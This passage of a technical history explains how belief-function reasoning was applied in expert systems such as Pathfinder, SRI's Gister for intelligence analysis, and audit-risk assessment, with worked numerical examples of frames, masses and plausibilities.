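Bayes' theorem lets experts make the easier judgement, how likely a finding is given a disease, and the program then calculates how likely the disease is given the finding. A typical belief-function system asked experts to judge directly from the finding to the disease, as MYCIN did. This was a practical disadvantage. Nathwani, for example, insisted that his frequencies were more reliable than his evoking strengths. The theory does not require experts to judge in this direction. In a 1993 article reprinted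 by Yager and Liu, Philippe Smets generalised Bayes' theorem to belief functions, so that a program can start from beliefs about findings given each hypothesis. However, Pathfinder's team had made its choice almost a decade before that article.

### Systems that used sets

Some builders did use belief functions with mass on sets, usually by keeping their frames small. *A Framework for Evidential-Reasoning Systems* (Lowrance, Garvey and Strat, 1986), from the research institute SRI, describes reasoning with several separate frames and stated links between them. Evidence enters in one frame and moves along the links until it reaches a frame that can answer the user's question.

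Suppose an analyst wants to know which of six locations a ship is in and which of five activities it is engaged in. A joint frame would have 30 members and about 1.07 billion non-empty subsets. Two separate frames would have 63 and 31 non-empty subsets, a total of 94. A link between them could record that a ship can load cargo only at a dock. A report that supports "loading" to degree 0.7 would then support the set of docks to the same degree, but not any particular dock.

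*Automating Argument Construction for Intelligence Analysis* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1987) reports that SRI had successfully applied belief-function methods to computer vision, to combining data from several sensors and to intelligence analysis. SRI's general-purpose program for this kind of reasoning was called Gister. An article on its military use from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists, describes how Gister keeps well-supported facts separate from the hypotheses that depend on them. A later version, Gister-CL, was still under development when Lowrance wrote its manual, *Evidential Reasoning with Gister-CL* (1997).

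Belief functions suit intelligence analysis better than medicine in some ways. An analyst may have no sensible prior for where a particular ship is, while a hospital may have records of thousands of earlier patients from which to estimate priors. The analyst's evidence also tends to come as separate reports of varying reliability, like the witness's testimony in the murder case.

Auditing has even smaller frames. Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are fair by collecting evidence about many objectives, such as whether the recorded sales happened. A 1992 article by Rajendra Srivastava and Shafer, reprinted by Yager and Liu, treats audit risk as the plausibility that a statement is not fair or that an objective is not met. Each question has only two answers, so a mass function has two free numbers, compared with one for a probability. For 100 objectives with separate frames,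 an auditor would need 200 numbers instead of 100.

If an auditor's two independent checks support the accuracy of an account to degrees 0.9 and 0.8, the plausibility that the account is wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while the belief that it is wrong is 0. The auditor can report a 2% risk of error without implying that there is evidence of one. If ten accounts each have independent support of 0.98, the belief that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or 0.817, so the plausibility of at least one error is 0.183. This calculation takes nine multiplications, although a joint frame for the ten accounts would have 1,024 members.

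In their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection, Dempster and Shafer say that the theory quickly became textbook material in artificial intelligence after 1981, and that by about 1990 it had powerful computational tools and a wide range of applications. But they were still hearing questions from the 1980s that faster algorithms had not answered, such as how to tell whether two bodies of evidence are independent and what to do if they aren't.
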